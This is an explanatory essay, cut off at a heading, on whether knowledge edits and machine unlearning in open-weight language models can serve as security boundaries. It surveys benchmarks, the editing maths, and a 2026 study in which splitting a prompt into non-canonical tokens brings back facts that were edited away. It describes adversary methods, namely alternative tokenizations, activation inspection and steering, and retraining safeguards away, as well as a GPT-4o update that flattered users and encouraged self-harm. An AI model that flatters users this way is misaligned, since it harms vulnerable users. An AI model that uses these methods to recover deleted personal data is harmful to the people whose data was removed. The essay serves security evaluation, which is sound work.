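# Can knowledge edits and machine unlearning in open-weight language models serve as security boundaries?

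## What a security boundary would require of an edit or a deletion

Knowledge editing and machine unlearning change a trained language model without retraining it from scratch. Editing replaces the model's answer for a chosen fact. Unlearning aims to stop the model from showing chosen data, facts or abilities. Suppose a company trains a model on web pages, one of which contains a woman's phone number. She asks the company to remove it, as data protection law in some places entitles her to do, and the company runs an unlearning method until the model no longer gives the number when asked. The company then publishes the model for anyone to download, and a stranger with a copy tries to recover the number.

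His options depend on how such a model works. A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are whole words, parts of words or single characters, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. A tokenizer divides incoming text into tokens, and it normally divides a given text in only one way, called the canonical tokenization. The same text can nearly always be divided in other ways. For example, if a tokenizer splits "unlearning" into "un" and "learning", the word could also be split into single letters, which would still be valid input for the model.

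The weights, or parameters, are the numbers (often billions of them) that the model uses to compute those probabilities from a sequence of tokens. Training adjusts them in many small steps, each of which changes a great many weights at once, so the woman's number is not stored in any particular place that the company could erase. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that a trained model, unlike a training set, does not work like a database from which one can delete a record.

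### What publishing the weights gives away

A company that keeps the weights on its own servers has protections besides the change to the model. It can filter inputs and outputs, keep logs, close the accounts of people who probe for private data, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens to these protections when the weights are public. A developer can still ship a filter with the model, but the user runs the software and can switch the filter off. The developer cannot see the queries or recall the model, because existing copies keep working on other people's machines.

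Casper and colleagues illustrate recall with two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Users can also retrain what they download, and people have already trained thousands of modified text models specifically to drop their safeguards. Casper and colleagues attribute the benefits of open models to the freedom to study and adapt them. A stranger who downloads the model has the same freedom, so the change to the weights has to provide all the protection.

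### Three claims about a deleted number

The company might tell the woman that its model does not normally output her number. This is a claim of non-disclosure, which the company could support by asking the model a few hundred questions phrased in ordinary ways.

To serve as a security boundary, an edit or deletion must prevent any adversary of a stated kind from recovering the information it was meant to remove. Testing this requires a threat model, which states what the adversary wants, knows and can do.

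Or it might claim retraining equivalence, which means that its model matches one trained without the page. That claim is about the model's history, not about the number or anyone trying to find it.

A model can satisfy one of these and fail the others. If the company has only trained the model to refuse questions about the woman, which researchers call suppression, the refusal gives non-disclosure, but the number may remain in the weights. Removal, in turn, doesn't guarantee non-disclosure. Bogen and colleagues point out that a company could remove every trace of a phone number from the training data, retrain, and still have a model that can produce the number, because the model has learned from other data what phone numbers look like. This is very unlikely for an arbitrary string of digits, and they acknowledge that removal may make such outputs less likely. Their other examples are more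 convincing. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images under Creative Commons licences, can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because its training data included people's holiday photographs. A model retrained without a patient's records might still infer the patient's state of health if a user types in the patient's address and age and the model has learned from data about similar people.

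Duplicates are also a problem. If the number appears on a second page that nobody found, even a perfectly retrained model may output it to anyone who asks.

### Matching a model that never saw the data

Retraining equivalence has an exact definition, which the other two claims lack. Write D for the training data and F for the forget set, the part whose influence has to go (here, the page with the phone number). Training involves chance: the weights start from random values, and the examples arrive in random order. Two runs on identical data therefore end with different weights, and a comparison of one model with another would show differences even if neither had ever seen the page. So the definition compares the whole spread of possible results. Let Θ_R be a retrained reference model, trained from scratch on D without F, and let Θ′ be the model that comes out of the unlearning procedure.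 Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, give exact unlearning as

L(Θ′) = L(Θ_R), for every D and every F within D,

where L stands for the probability distribution over the weights. In words: any particular set of weights is exactly as likely to come out of training on everything and then unlearning F as out of never having used F.

Hardly any large model can meet that. The usual relaxation borrows from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation reveals about any one record in its data. It sets two tolerances, ε and δ, and requires for every set S of possible weights that

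Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] + δ

and the same with Θ′ and Θ_R exchanged. Here ε limits the factor by which the two probabilities may differ, and δ is a small allowance on top. With both at zero the exact definition returns.

The inequality is useful for security because it holds for "every set S". The weights that pass any given test form such a set, so the inequality covers every test someone might run on the weights, including ones nobody has invented yet. Suppose, using invented figures, that the stranger's best procedure finds the right seven digits once in ten million runs on a retrained reference model, which is no better than a guess. With ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, the same procedure succeeds on the unlearned model at most about 1.3 times in a million. With δ at one in a hundred, the inequality would allow it to succeed in one run out of a hundred, which would protect the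 woman very little.

Yoon and colleagues allow a weaker version that compares outputs instead of weights. An evaluator gives both models the same prompts, has them choose tokens by the same rule, and measures how far their answers differ. This is far easier than comparing weights, but the guarantee covers only the prompts tested, and an adversary with the weights has no reason to use only those prompts.

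For large language models, the strong version is mostly an ideal. Bogen and colleagues note that nearly all methods with a proof of approximate removal were developed for older kinds of machine learning, such as classifiers, and do not directly apply to large language models. Methods that give exact removal with less computation than full retraining need a special training process from the start, so nobody can apply them to an already trained model like Llama 3 405B.

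### What most of the work called unlearning does

Yoon and colleagues argue that researchers should reserve the term "machine unlearning" for retraining equivalence with a precisely specified forget set. They say most papers that use the term present other methods. Some of these methods lower the probability of particular outputs (suppression). Some scramble the model's internal representations when a forbidden topic comes up, so that its answers turn vague or confused. Others replace one answer with another (editing) or train the model to reply that it does not know. Others leave the weights alone and filter the prompts or the output, which does nothing for an open-weight model.

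They accept these aims but object that the shared word suggests a shared guarantee. In one of their examples, a developer trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model, and later has to unlearn it. If the test only checks whether the model still answers the questions in that dataset, a model that refuses to answer will pass. But the stolen data may also have made the model better at mathematics in general, and a retrained reference model would lack that improvement.

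They then go through four benchmarks that the field relies on. *TOFU* is the closest to the strict definition. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, trained models on all of it, and set the task of forgetting 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are fictional, this training is the models' only source of knowledge about them, and producing a reference model requires only one more round of training, on the remaining authors. For each question, the experimenters compute a truth ratio, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased correct one, with an adjustment for length. A statistical test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) then compares the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with the distribution in the reference model. The test's p-value is the forgetting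 score, and higher is better.

This test makes the right comparison, but a high p-value only means that the test found no difference, and the smallest task has just 40 questions for detecting one. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) demonstrates that the score also depends on the wording chosen for the correct answer. Yoon and colleagues are concerned that several later studies use TOFU's questions without the reference model and count any failure to reproduce the answer as forgetting.

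*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models forget news articles or the Harry Potter books, and scores six properties. It measures verbatim memory and factual knowledge with ROUGE, the overlap between the model's text and the original, and treats lower scores as better. Yoon and colleagues object that a model retrained without the deleted text would often score above zero because it can guess some answers, while a model that refuses every question scores close to zero but doesn't resemble a retrained model. For privacy, MUSE does compare the unlearned model with a retrained one. It measures how often a membership inference attack succeeds on each, meaning how often the attack can tell from a model's response to a text whether that text was in the training data. A method can fail this test by suppressing the deleted text too strongly. If the model assigns the text an abnormally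 low probability, an attacker can infer that it was removed, and a model that becomes incoherent whenever one woman's name is mentioned also gives the attacker a clue. Of the eight methods that Lee and colleagues tried, only one avoided severe leakage.

The remaining two benchmarks have no retrained reference. *RWKU* (2024) targets knowledge of 200 famous people and tests the model with 13,131 probes, 6,984 of which are adversarial attempts to reach that knowledge by other routes. WMDP, introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), covers hazardous knowledge with 3,668 four-choice questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to the count in *TULIP* (2026). A method succeeds on WMDP if accuracy falls, ideally to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Yoon and colleagues conclude that RWKU tests how robustly a method suppresses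 knowledge and that WMDP tests whether an ability has declined.

This criticism seems right as a reading of the benchmarks, but it is less damaging if the question is security. More than half of RWKU's probes come from an imagined opponent, while TOFU's main score is rigorous about the reference but involves no opponent. RWKU is therefore closer to testing a security boundary, even though its opponent can do little more than write prompts.

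### When nobody can write down the forget set

The obvious objection to Yoon and colleagues' definition is that it suits the woman with the phone number but almost nobody who works on dangerous knowledge. A developer who wants a model to be useless for making a pathogen has no list of the training documents that gave it the relevant knowledge. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) calls it unrealistic to find a forget set that contains all the harmful information, and *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) adds that in practice the forget set need not come from the model's training data. It serves as examples of what to remove.

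Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, turn this reply into a definition. They call the removal of specific examples "untraining". They use "unlearning" for taking some examples of a behaviour and removing the whole behaviour, so that the result matches a model trained without any data of that kind. (Yoon and colleagues would instead use "unlearning" for the removal of specific examples.) The two tasks can call for opposite actions. If the examples are typical ones that the model would have got right without training on them, untraining them means leaving the model almost unchanged, while removing the behaviour takes a large change. A phone number, by contrast, is an arbitrary fact that the model can only have memorized.

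They acknowledge a gap in their definition. A handful of examples does not determine which behaviour they are examples of, and usually nobody can list the full set of examples whose absence defines the reference model. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) raise the more practical difficulty that a model may rebuild a dangerous ability from harmless knowledge it was supposed to keep. They therefore regard privacy as the most workable use of unlearning, since it concerns identifiable pieces of data.

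Yoon and colleagues answer that a goal without a forget set is still worthwhile but should have another name. They may well be right about the name, but a security boundary requires a description of the knowledge and a description of the adversary, not a forget set. A developer can supply both descriptions for a phone number or for virology, but much of the literature is vague about the adversary.

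### What the adversary can do

The weakest adversary can only send the model text, perhaps cleverly worded, and read its replies, as any customer of a hosted model can. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) notes that RMU, the unlearning method introduced with WMDP, assumed this kind of adversary.

An adversary with a copy of the model can also feed it arbitrary token sequences. A hosted service normally accepts text and tokenizes it, so the model receives the canonical tokenization. The adversary can skip the tokenizer and split the same question into tokens in any other valid way. A 2026 experiment tested edited models with such alternative tokenizations.

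He can also read the activations, the intermediate values that each layer computes between the question and the answer. If the model still produces the phone number in its middle layers and suppresses it near the end, he can look for it in the middle layers. He can also alter the activations while the model runs, for instance by subtracting the pattern that appears when the model processes a forbidden topic.

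Anyone who has the original weights can compare them with the published model to find where the developer made the change. But they can get the woman's number without this comparison, by asking the original model for it. An edit or deletion can therefore be a security boundary only if the developer never released the earlier version, which rules out models that were already public before they were edited or unlearned. In their threat model, Łucki and colleagues assumed access to the original, or to a substitute that they made by training the protection away.

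The last step, further training, is the hardest to judge because training can add knowledge to a model as well as recover knowledge already there. Łucki and colleagues sensibly propose that unlearning has failed if somebody can recover a significant part of the knowledge without changing the weights, or by training on data with little or no relation to it. The methods they tested did badly by this rule, because the researchers recovered most of the hazardous knowledge.

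The rule matters differently for private facts and published knowledge. A stranger who does not know the phone number cannot train the model on it, so if the number is really gone from the weights, further training will not recover it any better than guessing. Dangerous biology is in textbooks and papers, so a determined user can teach it to the model again. Casper and colleagues accept that enough training on enough data undoes any safeguard, and that resistance to tampering can at best make this laborious. A developer who claims a security boundary for published knowledge therefore has to state how much data and computing an adversary would need to restore it.

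## How a localized edit rewrites one fact

Editing methods require a fact to have three parts: a subject, a relation and an object. In the case of the woman's phone number, she is the subject, "has the phone number" is the relation and the digits are the object. The examples in the literature are mostly harmless, such as "The Space Needle is located in Seattle." An edit might make the model answer Paris instead.

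The models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and every layer adds to it in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier positions. A feed-forward step then processes each position separately, multiplying the hidden state by one matrix, applying a simple nonlinear function, and multiplying the result by a second matrix. The editing methods in this section change only that second matrix, in one or a few layers near the middle of the stack. Researchers call this approach locate-then-edit because it starts by searching for the components that hold the fact.

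### Tracing where the model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) did this search in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, using a method they named causal tracing. They run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and they save every hidden state. In the second, they add random noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which makes the right answer much less probable. The third run has the same noise, but at one chosen layer and token they restore the hidden state from the first run. If the right answer becomes more probable again, that state carried information about the fact.

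"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" reports averages over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, already knew. Adding noise to the subject's name cut the average probability of the right answer from 27 per cent to about 8.5 per cent. Restoring a single hidden state, at layer 15 and the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. The researchers then tested each layer's feed-forward and attention steps separately. Restoring the output of either step in a single layer had almost no effect, so they restored it in ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last subject token, the feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6.

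They inferred from this that feed-forward layers in the middle of the stack recall stored facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt. This pattern is an average, and there are exceptions. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was the first word, "Windows". *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) raised the further problem that tracing may be a poor guide to where an edit works best.

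### The ROME update

Meng and colleagues then treated the second feed-forward matrix, W, as a memory that links keys to values. A key is the list of numbers that enters W when the model reads the end of a subject's name. The value is W's output, which the layer adds to the hidden state. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), has three steps.

The method first finds a key k for the subject by running the model on short texts that end with the subject's name and averaging the inputs to W. It then searches for a value v that would make the model predict the new object if the layer produced v at the end of the subject's name. A penalty in this search discourages values that change how the model represents the kind of thing the subject is. The third step, the only one that changes the weights, edits W so that k produces v.

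The third step has an exact solution. Put all the keys already in the memory side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and their values as the columns of V. Assume that training has left W as the matrix with the smallest total squared error ‖WK − V‖². Writing C for KKᵀ, where ᵀ means that rows and columns change places, this implies

WC = VKᵀ.

ROME looks for a new matrix W′ that keeps the same error as small as possible and also satisfies W′k = v exactly. The textbook way to impose such a condition, a Lagrange multiplier, adds one unknown vector Λ:

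W′C = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ.

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ. Since C is symmetric, and assuming that it has an inverse C⁻¹, this becomes W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. To find Λ, multiply both sides by k and use W′k = v. The result is Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k), and therefore

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

Here v − Wk is the difference between the desired value and the one the old matrix gives. The row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ determines which inputs the change affects, and the denominator is a single number that scales the change so that the new matrix maps k exactly to v. Nobody has a list of the keys in a trained model, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

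The formula also gives the effect on every other input. If some other text produces the key q, the output of the layer changes by

W′q − Wq = (v − Wk) · (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

So every input receives the same change, scaled by a number that depends on how its key relates to k. The factor C⁻¹ steers the edit away from directions that many existing keys use. The change to the weights is one column times one row, a rank-one matrix. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how this regularity can reveal the edited layer.

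### Three tests of an edit

Researchers usually judge an edited model by three criteria. Reliability (or efficacy) means the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Generalization means it also gives the new answer to paraphrases of that prompt. Locality (or specificity) means other facts stay as they were. For example, after an edit that makes Michael Jordan a baseball player, the model should still name basketball as Kobe Bryant's sport.

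For these tests, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, each with paraphrases and with questions about neighbouring subjects for which the old answer is correct. The percentages below come from 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each tested separately. In the first two columns, a case counts as a success if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the true one, and in the last column, if the true object is still more probable.

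| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Further training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same with a cap on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

An edit made by ordinary training carries over to paraphrases but damages neighbouring facts. Adding the cap protects those facts, but the edit then carries over less well to paraphrases. ROME does well on both, which was a substantial improvement over earlier editors.

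The scoring is a better test of whether an edit corrects a fact than of whether it hides a secret. A paraphrase passes if the new object is more probable than the old one, however probable the old one remains. On average, the new object's probability exceeded the old one's by 97.9 percentage points for the edited prompt, but by only 62.7 for paraphrases. Edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. A company that edits the answer to "What is this woman's number?" may leave the answer to "Whose number is this?" unchanged.

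### An example with one layer

A toy model of one linear layer shows the conflict between generalization and locality. The numbers are invented to illustrate the formula.

If C is the identity matrix and every key has length one, the multiplier for another key q is kᵀq, the cosine of the angle between q and the edited key k. We call this cosine the overlap c. An input whose key has overlap c with the edited key receives a fraction c of the change.

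Now let the margin be the score of the new answer (Paris) minus the score of the old one (Seattle), and assume that it depends linearly on the layer's output. Before the edit it is −1 for every input considered here. The edit raises it to +1 at k, a change of 2, so at overlap c the margin becomes

−1 + 2c.

Suppose an unusual way of entering the same question about the Space Needle produces a key with overlap 0.4. Its margin is −0.2, so the model still answers Seattle. Another Seattle landmark, which the edit should leave alone, has a key with overlap 0.5. It receives more of the change than the Space Needle question, and its margin rises to zero, so the right answer no longer has a lead.

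A stronger edit does not solve this. If the change at k has size s instead of 2, the answer to the unusual question changes to Paris only when 0.4s is greater than 1, so s must be above 2.5. The neighbour keeps its right answer only when s is below 2. No value of s meets both conditions, because the update's effect on a question depends on how much the question's key overlaps with k, not on what the question means. The editor could add the unusual question's own key as a second edit, but that requires knowing about the question in advance.

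Real models differ from this example in that C is not the identity, margins vary from fact to fact, and the later layers are not linear. ROME also gets some protection from averaging k over different texts placed before the subject, but these texts don't change how the tokenizer divides the subject's name.

### Editing thousands of facts

ROME fits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. The keys of all the facts to be edited become the columns of a matrix K₁ and their new values the columns of V₁. With R = V₁ − WK₁ for the differences between the wanted and the present values, the change to W is

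Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

C₀ has the same role as C and includes a weight that sets how much old knowledge counts relative to new. MEMIT also spreads the edit across several layers, layers 3 through 8 in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, so that no single matrix has to change much.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME and MEMIT share an aim but differ in how strictly they enforce the new value v. ROME requires the edited layer to output v exactly, while MEMIT minimizes the error in v together with the error on old knowledge. For a single fact in one layer, MEMIT's formula reduces to ROME's with 1 added to the denominator, so the layer's output falls short of v. The shortfall grows with the weight given to old knowledge.

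MEMIT outperforms ROME when there are many edits. After MEMIT made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, the model favoured the new answer over the old one for 98.9 per cent of edited prompts and 88.6 per cent of paraphrases, while the score for neighbouring subjects fell from 83.5 to 73.7. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, ended at about 50 on all three measures. With only a few edits, ROME generalized better but did slightly more damage to neighbours, the same trade-off as in the toy example. Meng and colleagues attribute this to ROME's strict condition. MEMIT also does worse when edits are made one at a time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used it to edit 2,000 facts in GPT-J in succession and found a continuous decline on neighbouring subjects.

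### Steering edits away from preserved knowledge

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove this damage by design. Let K₀ hold the keys of knowledge to be preserved, estimated in practice from 100,000 facts drawn from Wikipedia. Some directions are ones that these keys hardly use. AlphaEdit builds a matrix P that keeps only the part of a change that lies in those directions, so that ΔPK₀ = 0 and hence

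(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

In words, the layer gives the same output as before for every preserved key. The change it adds to W is

RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹,

where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, which the method also tries not to disturb, and I is the identity matrix.

The guarantee is exact only if the preserved keys leave some directions entirely unused. They rarely do, so Fang and colleagues treat barely used directions as free. The guarantee also covers only the sampled knowledge. After 2,000 edits to the eight-billion-parameter LLaMA3, AlphaEdit scored 98.9 on edited prompts and 94.2 on paraphrases, against about 65 on both for MEMIT. On neighbouring subjects it scored 67.9, above MEMIT's 51.6 but below the unedited model's 89.5.

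The toy layer shows that protecting a neighbour can increase or reduce an edit's coverage. If the update excludes the neighbour's direction completely but keeps the full change at k, the unusual question receives a fraction (0.4 − 0.5t)/0.75 of that change, where t is the overlap between its key and the neighbour's. If t is zero, the fraction is 0.53 and the edit now barely succeeds. If t is 0.4, the fraction drops to 0.27 and the margin to −0.47, so the old answer leads by more than before. AlphaEdit protects many directions at once, and a question whose key resembles k only along those directions will receive no change.

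In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) independently tested the method and obtained nearly the same three scores on the original models after 2,000 edits. However, the edited models often generated incoherent text, and the study could not determine whether the method or the published code was at fault. At 5,000 edits, all three scores were near 50 on each of the four models tested. GPT-J recovered by 10,000 edits, which the study does not explain. On two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, the method failed even at 2,000 edits, probably because their layers have a different structure. After about 5,000 edits, LLaMA3 also became worse at distinguishing harmless requests from those it should refuse. A developer who makes thousands of edits to protect privacy could therefore weaken the model's ability to refuse the right requests.

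### Deleting a fact by changing it to a refusal

To use editing for deletion, the developer chooses "unknown" or a refusal as the new object. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared five editors used this way with four common unlearning methods in *Editing as Unlearning*, a paper for the AI conference AAAI. The scores below come from their 2025 preprint. In the main experiment, they tried to make Llama2-7B forget the answers to 40 questions about real authors and world facts, which it had learned in its original training. They scored the overlap between the model's replies and the correct answers from 0 to 1, and the model scored 0.82 before any change. GPT-4 wrote the rephrased questions.

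| Method | Forgotten facts | The same, rephrased | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Preference training | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Lower scores are better in the first two columns, and higher scores are better in the last. Gradient difference trains the model away from the answers it should forget while training it to keep others, and preference training rewards it for answering "I don't know". The WISE editor stores its changes in an additional memory. ROME's scores come from a broken model, because 40 successive edits destroyed nearly everything else along with the targets.

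Li and colleagues conclude that editing methods, especially AlphaEdit and WISE, are strong baselines for unlearning knowledge from a model's original training. The older unlearning methods mostly did better on facts the model had just learned from invented contracts. In Llama2-7B, AlphaEdit cut the score on the contract facts it was meant to remove to 0.05, but the score on the other contract facts was only 0.25.

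They also propose two improvements. In one, the model first writes a refusal suited to each question, which made AlphaEdit's replies more sensible and more stable when questions were rephrased. The other joins five questions into a single edit, since many questions can share one refusal. This raised ROME and MEMIT to 1.62 and 1.63 for 80 facts, close to AlphaEdit's 1.64, on a scale where 2 is perfect and 1 means a useless model or no forgetting.

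These results are good evidence that editing can stop a model from giving an answer to ordinary questions, but weak evidence that the answer has been removed. The preprint also measures the probability of the correct answer. On the forgotten facts, AlphaEdit scores 0.35, the same as GRACE, an editor that left most of the replies intact. The measure looks unreliable, because MEMIT's broken model scores 0.82, but it shows no sign of removal. If an open-weight release of a WISE-edited model includes the original parameters alongside WISE's additional memory, a user can leave that memory out.

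If an edit is meant to correct a fact, failing on an unusual input is a minor problem, but if it is meant to delete the fact, one such failure can reveal it. In the toy layer, the old answer returns for any form of the question with an overlap below 0.5. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) measures how often splitting the text into different tokens brings back the old answer in real edited models.

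## The same text in different tokens: the 2026 tokenization test

MEMIT, AlphaEdit and similar editors compute their changes from sentences tokenized in the usual way. If a user enters the same sentence split into different tokens, it may produce a different key in the edited layers, and the edit may then have too little effect.

### How many ways there are to divide a text

Most tokenizers today use byte-pair encoding. To build the vocabulary, a program starts with single characters and repeatedly finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large collection of text. It adds each joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token and records the order of the merges. To tokenize a new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in that order until none fits. The result is the canonical tokenization, but the shorter pieces also stay in the vocabulary.

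Llama 2's tokenizer splits the word "Tokens" into "Tok" and "ens", but its vocabulary also contains "Tok", "en" and "s", which spell the same word. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted 52 valid divisions of this word. The counts for separate words multiply, so a sentence of ten words with 50 divisions each has 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, divisions. For the abstract of their paper, they calculated more than 10²⁶⁷.

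Training normally uses only the canonical tokenization of a text. Llama 2 puts nearly all of its probability for "Tokens" on the split into "Tok" and "ens". But the other tokenizations still carry information. Geh and colleagues combined the probabilities that each of three models gave to several tokenizations of the same text, and all three did better on question-answering benchmarks than with the canonical tokenization alone.

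### Why models can still read oddly divided text

An unusual tokenization is useful to an adversary only if the model can still understand the text. Zheng, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Broken Tokens?* (2025), using 20 benchmarks and three instruction-tuned models, meaning models further trained to answer requests. They entered each question in a randomly chosen alternative tokenization and compared the score with the usual one. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4 per cent of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7 per cent and OLMo-2-7B 73.1 per cent. When they split the text into single characters, the figures fell to 90.8, 79.4 and 62.0 per cent. The models generally did worse as the text was split into more pieces.

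Base models, which have had only their first round of training, behave very differently. Given a request split into single characters, the base versions of Llama and OLMo 2 wrote strings of half-words. Zheng and colleagues tested whether these models had failed to recognize the words or had only failed to reply properly. They asked both versions of Llama-3.1-8B to repeat a single oddly divided word, and the base model did so almost as often as the instruction-tuned one (90.8 against 92.0 per cent). They then asked the models which of two words was misspelled, when the misspelled word was tokenized normally and the correct one was oddly divided. The two versions scored 48.2 and 55.8 per cent, where guessing would score 50.

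So both versions recognize the word and apparently treat the odd division as a spelling mistake. A base model has learned to continue a text in the same style, so it keeps making similar mistakes and soon writes nonsense. An instruction-tuned model has learned to write a clean reply to any message. Zheng and colleagues supported this explanation by instruction-tuning a small Llama model in several ways. The model lost its ability to handle oddly divided text when they left out the markers that separate the request from the reply.

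This tolerance depends on the language. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the test on six tasks in 27 languages. Under random tokenizations, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8 per cent of its score on average, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4 per cent and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9 per cent, while scores in English remained comparatively stable. Most of the loss remained when they used only alternatives with nearly the same number of tokens as the canonical tokenization, so longer input was not the main cause.

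Other researchers have found that alternative tokenizations can also weaken a model's safety training. This section concerns facts that a developer has edited away.

### How the test worked

In *The Tokens Remember*, a preprint of September 2026, Manit Baser, Aditya Nawal, Dinil Mon Divakaran and Mohan Gurusamy tested whether edits still work when the same text is split into different tokens. Their adversary has the released model and can enter any sequence of tokens and read the activations. He doesn't have the original model, its old answers or its training data, and he doesn't know which method the developer used. This adversary is weaker than the one Łucki and colleagues assumed.

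The test covers five instruction-tuned models: Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Tulu 3 and Tulu 3.1, each with eight billion parameters, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. It also covers six techniques, including AlphaEdit and MEMIT. RECT and PRUNE limit how much an edit may change the weights, to protect the model's general abilities. CoME removes the outdated fact while inserting the new one. Locate-then-Unlearn (LTU) looks for the neurons (single units inside the feed-forward layers) that serve a particular task and unlearns them.

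The facts come from six datasets. CounterFact, Known-1000, MQuAKE and RippleEdits come from research on editing. World Facts and Real Authors are parts of TOFU, the unlearning benchmark with the invented authors. These two parts contain real-world questions, which TOFU uses to check whether unlearning has left other knowledge intact. The models learned these facts in their original training, so this test has no retrained reference model for comparison.

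For each fact, Baser and colleagues first entered the prompt in its canonical tokenization and kept the fact only if the unedited model answered correctly. They then applied one of the techniques and entered the same prompt in 30 alternative tokenizations. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses its most probable next token, so the old answer could not reappear through random sampling. Every alternative spelled exactly the same text, so any difference between the replies must come from the tokenization, which a test with paraphrases could not have shown.

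The bypass rate for a fact is the share of alternatives that bring back the old answer:

bypass rate = (number of alternative tokenizations whose reply contains the old answer) / 30.

An edit that held under all 30 tokenizations would score zero.

### How often the old answer came back

The mean bypass rate is 38.6 per cent across all 180 combinations of five models, six datasets and six techniques. Each mean in this table is the average of the 30 results that Baser and colleagues report for that technique.

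| Technique | Mean bypass rate (%) | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 34.0 | 19.7 | 47.3 |
| CoME | 35.4 | 21.1 | 48.3 |
| PRUNE | 38.6 | 24.0 | 49.5 |
| MEMIT | 39.2 | 24.6 | 50.3 |
| RECT | 41.5 | 24.2 | 51.6 |
| LTU | 42.8 | 26.9 | 58.9 |

The text of the preprint gives the range as 19 to 57 per cent, but the detailed results go up to 58.9 per cent, for LTU on Real Authors with Tulu 3.1. This discrepancy does not affect the argument. The lowest of the 180 results, 19.7 per cent, matters more because it means that even in the best case, about one in five alternative tokenizations still gave the old answer. The choice of technique made less difference than their different designs might suggest.

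In one example, Baser and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make Llama 3 attribute the novel *1984* to George R. R. Martin. With the canonical tokenization, the edited model gave Martin as the author and added that the book came out in 1979. When they split "The novel" into small pieces, some of them single letters, the model attributed the book to George Orwell and gave the correct year, 1949. A slightly coarser split, which began with "Th" and "e", produced a third author, Michael Moorcock.

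All three versions split the title the same way, into "198" and "4", so the edit can miss even when the title reaches the model in its usual tokens. This can happen because attention mixes information from the earlier words into the hidden state at the title, and those words were split into unfamiliar tokens.

Replies like "Michael Moorcock" are common. With AlphaEdit on CounterFact in Llama 3, 47.3 per cent of the alternative tokenizations produced the old answer, 20.7 per cent the new one and 32.0 per cent neither. On most of the datasets, the old answer usually appeared more often than the new one. On World Facts, however, AlphaEdit's new answer appeared under 38 to 68 per cent of the alternatives, depending on the model, and the old one under 21 to 26 per cent. LTU produced very few new answers anywhere, and often about half of its replies contained neither answer, so it seems to have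 disrupted recall more than it replaced one answer with another.

### What the bypass rate mixes together

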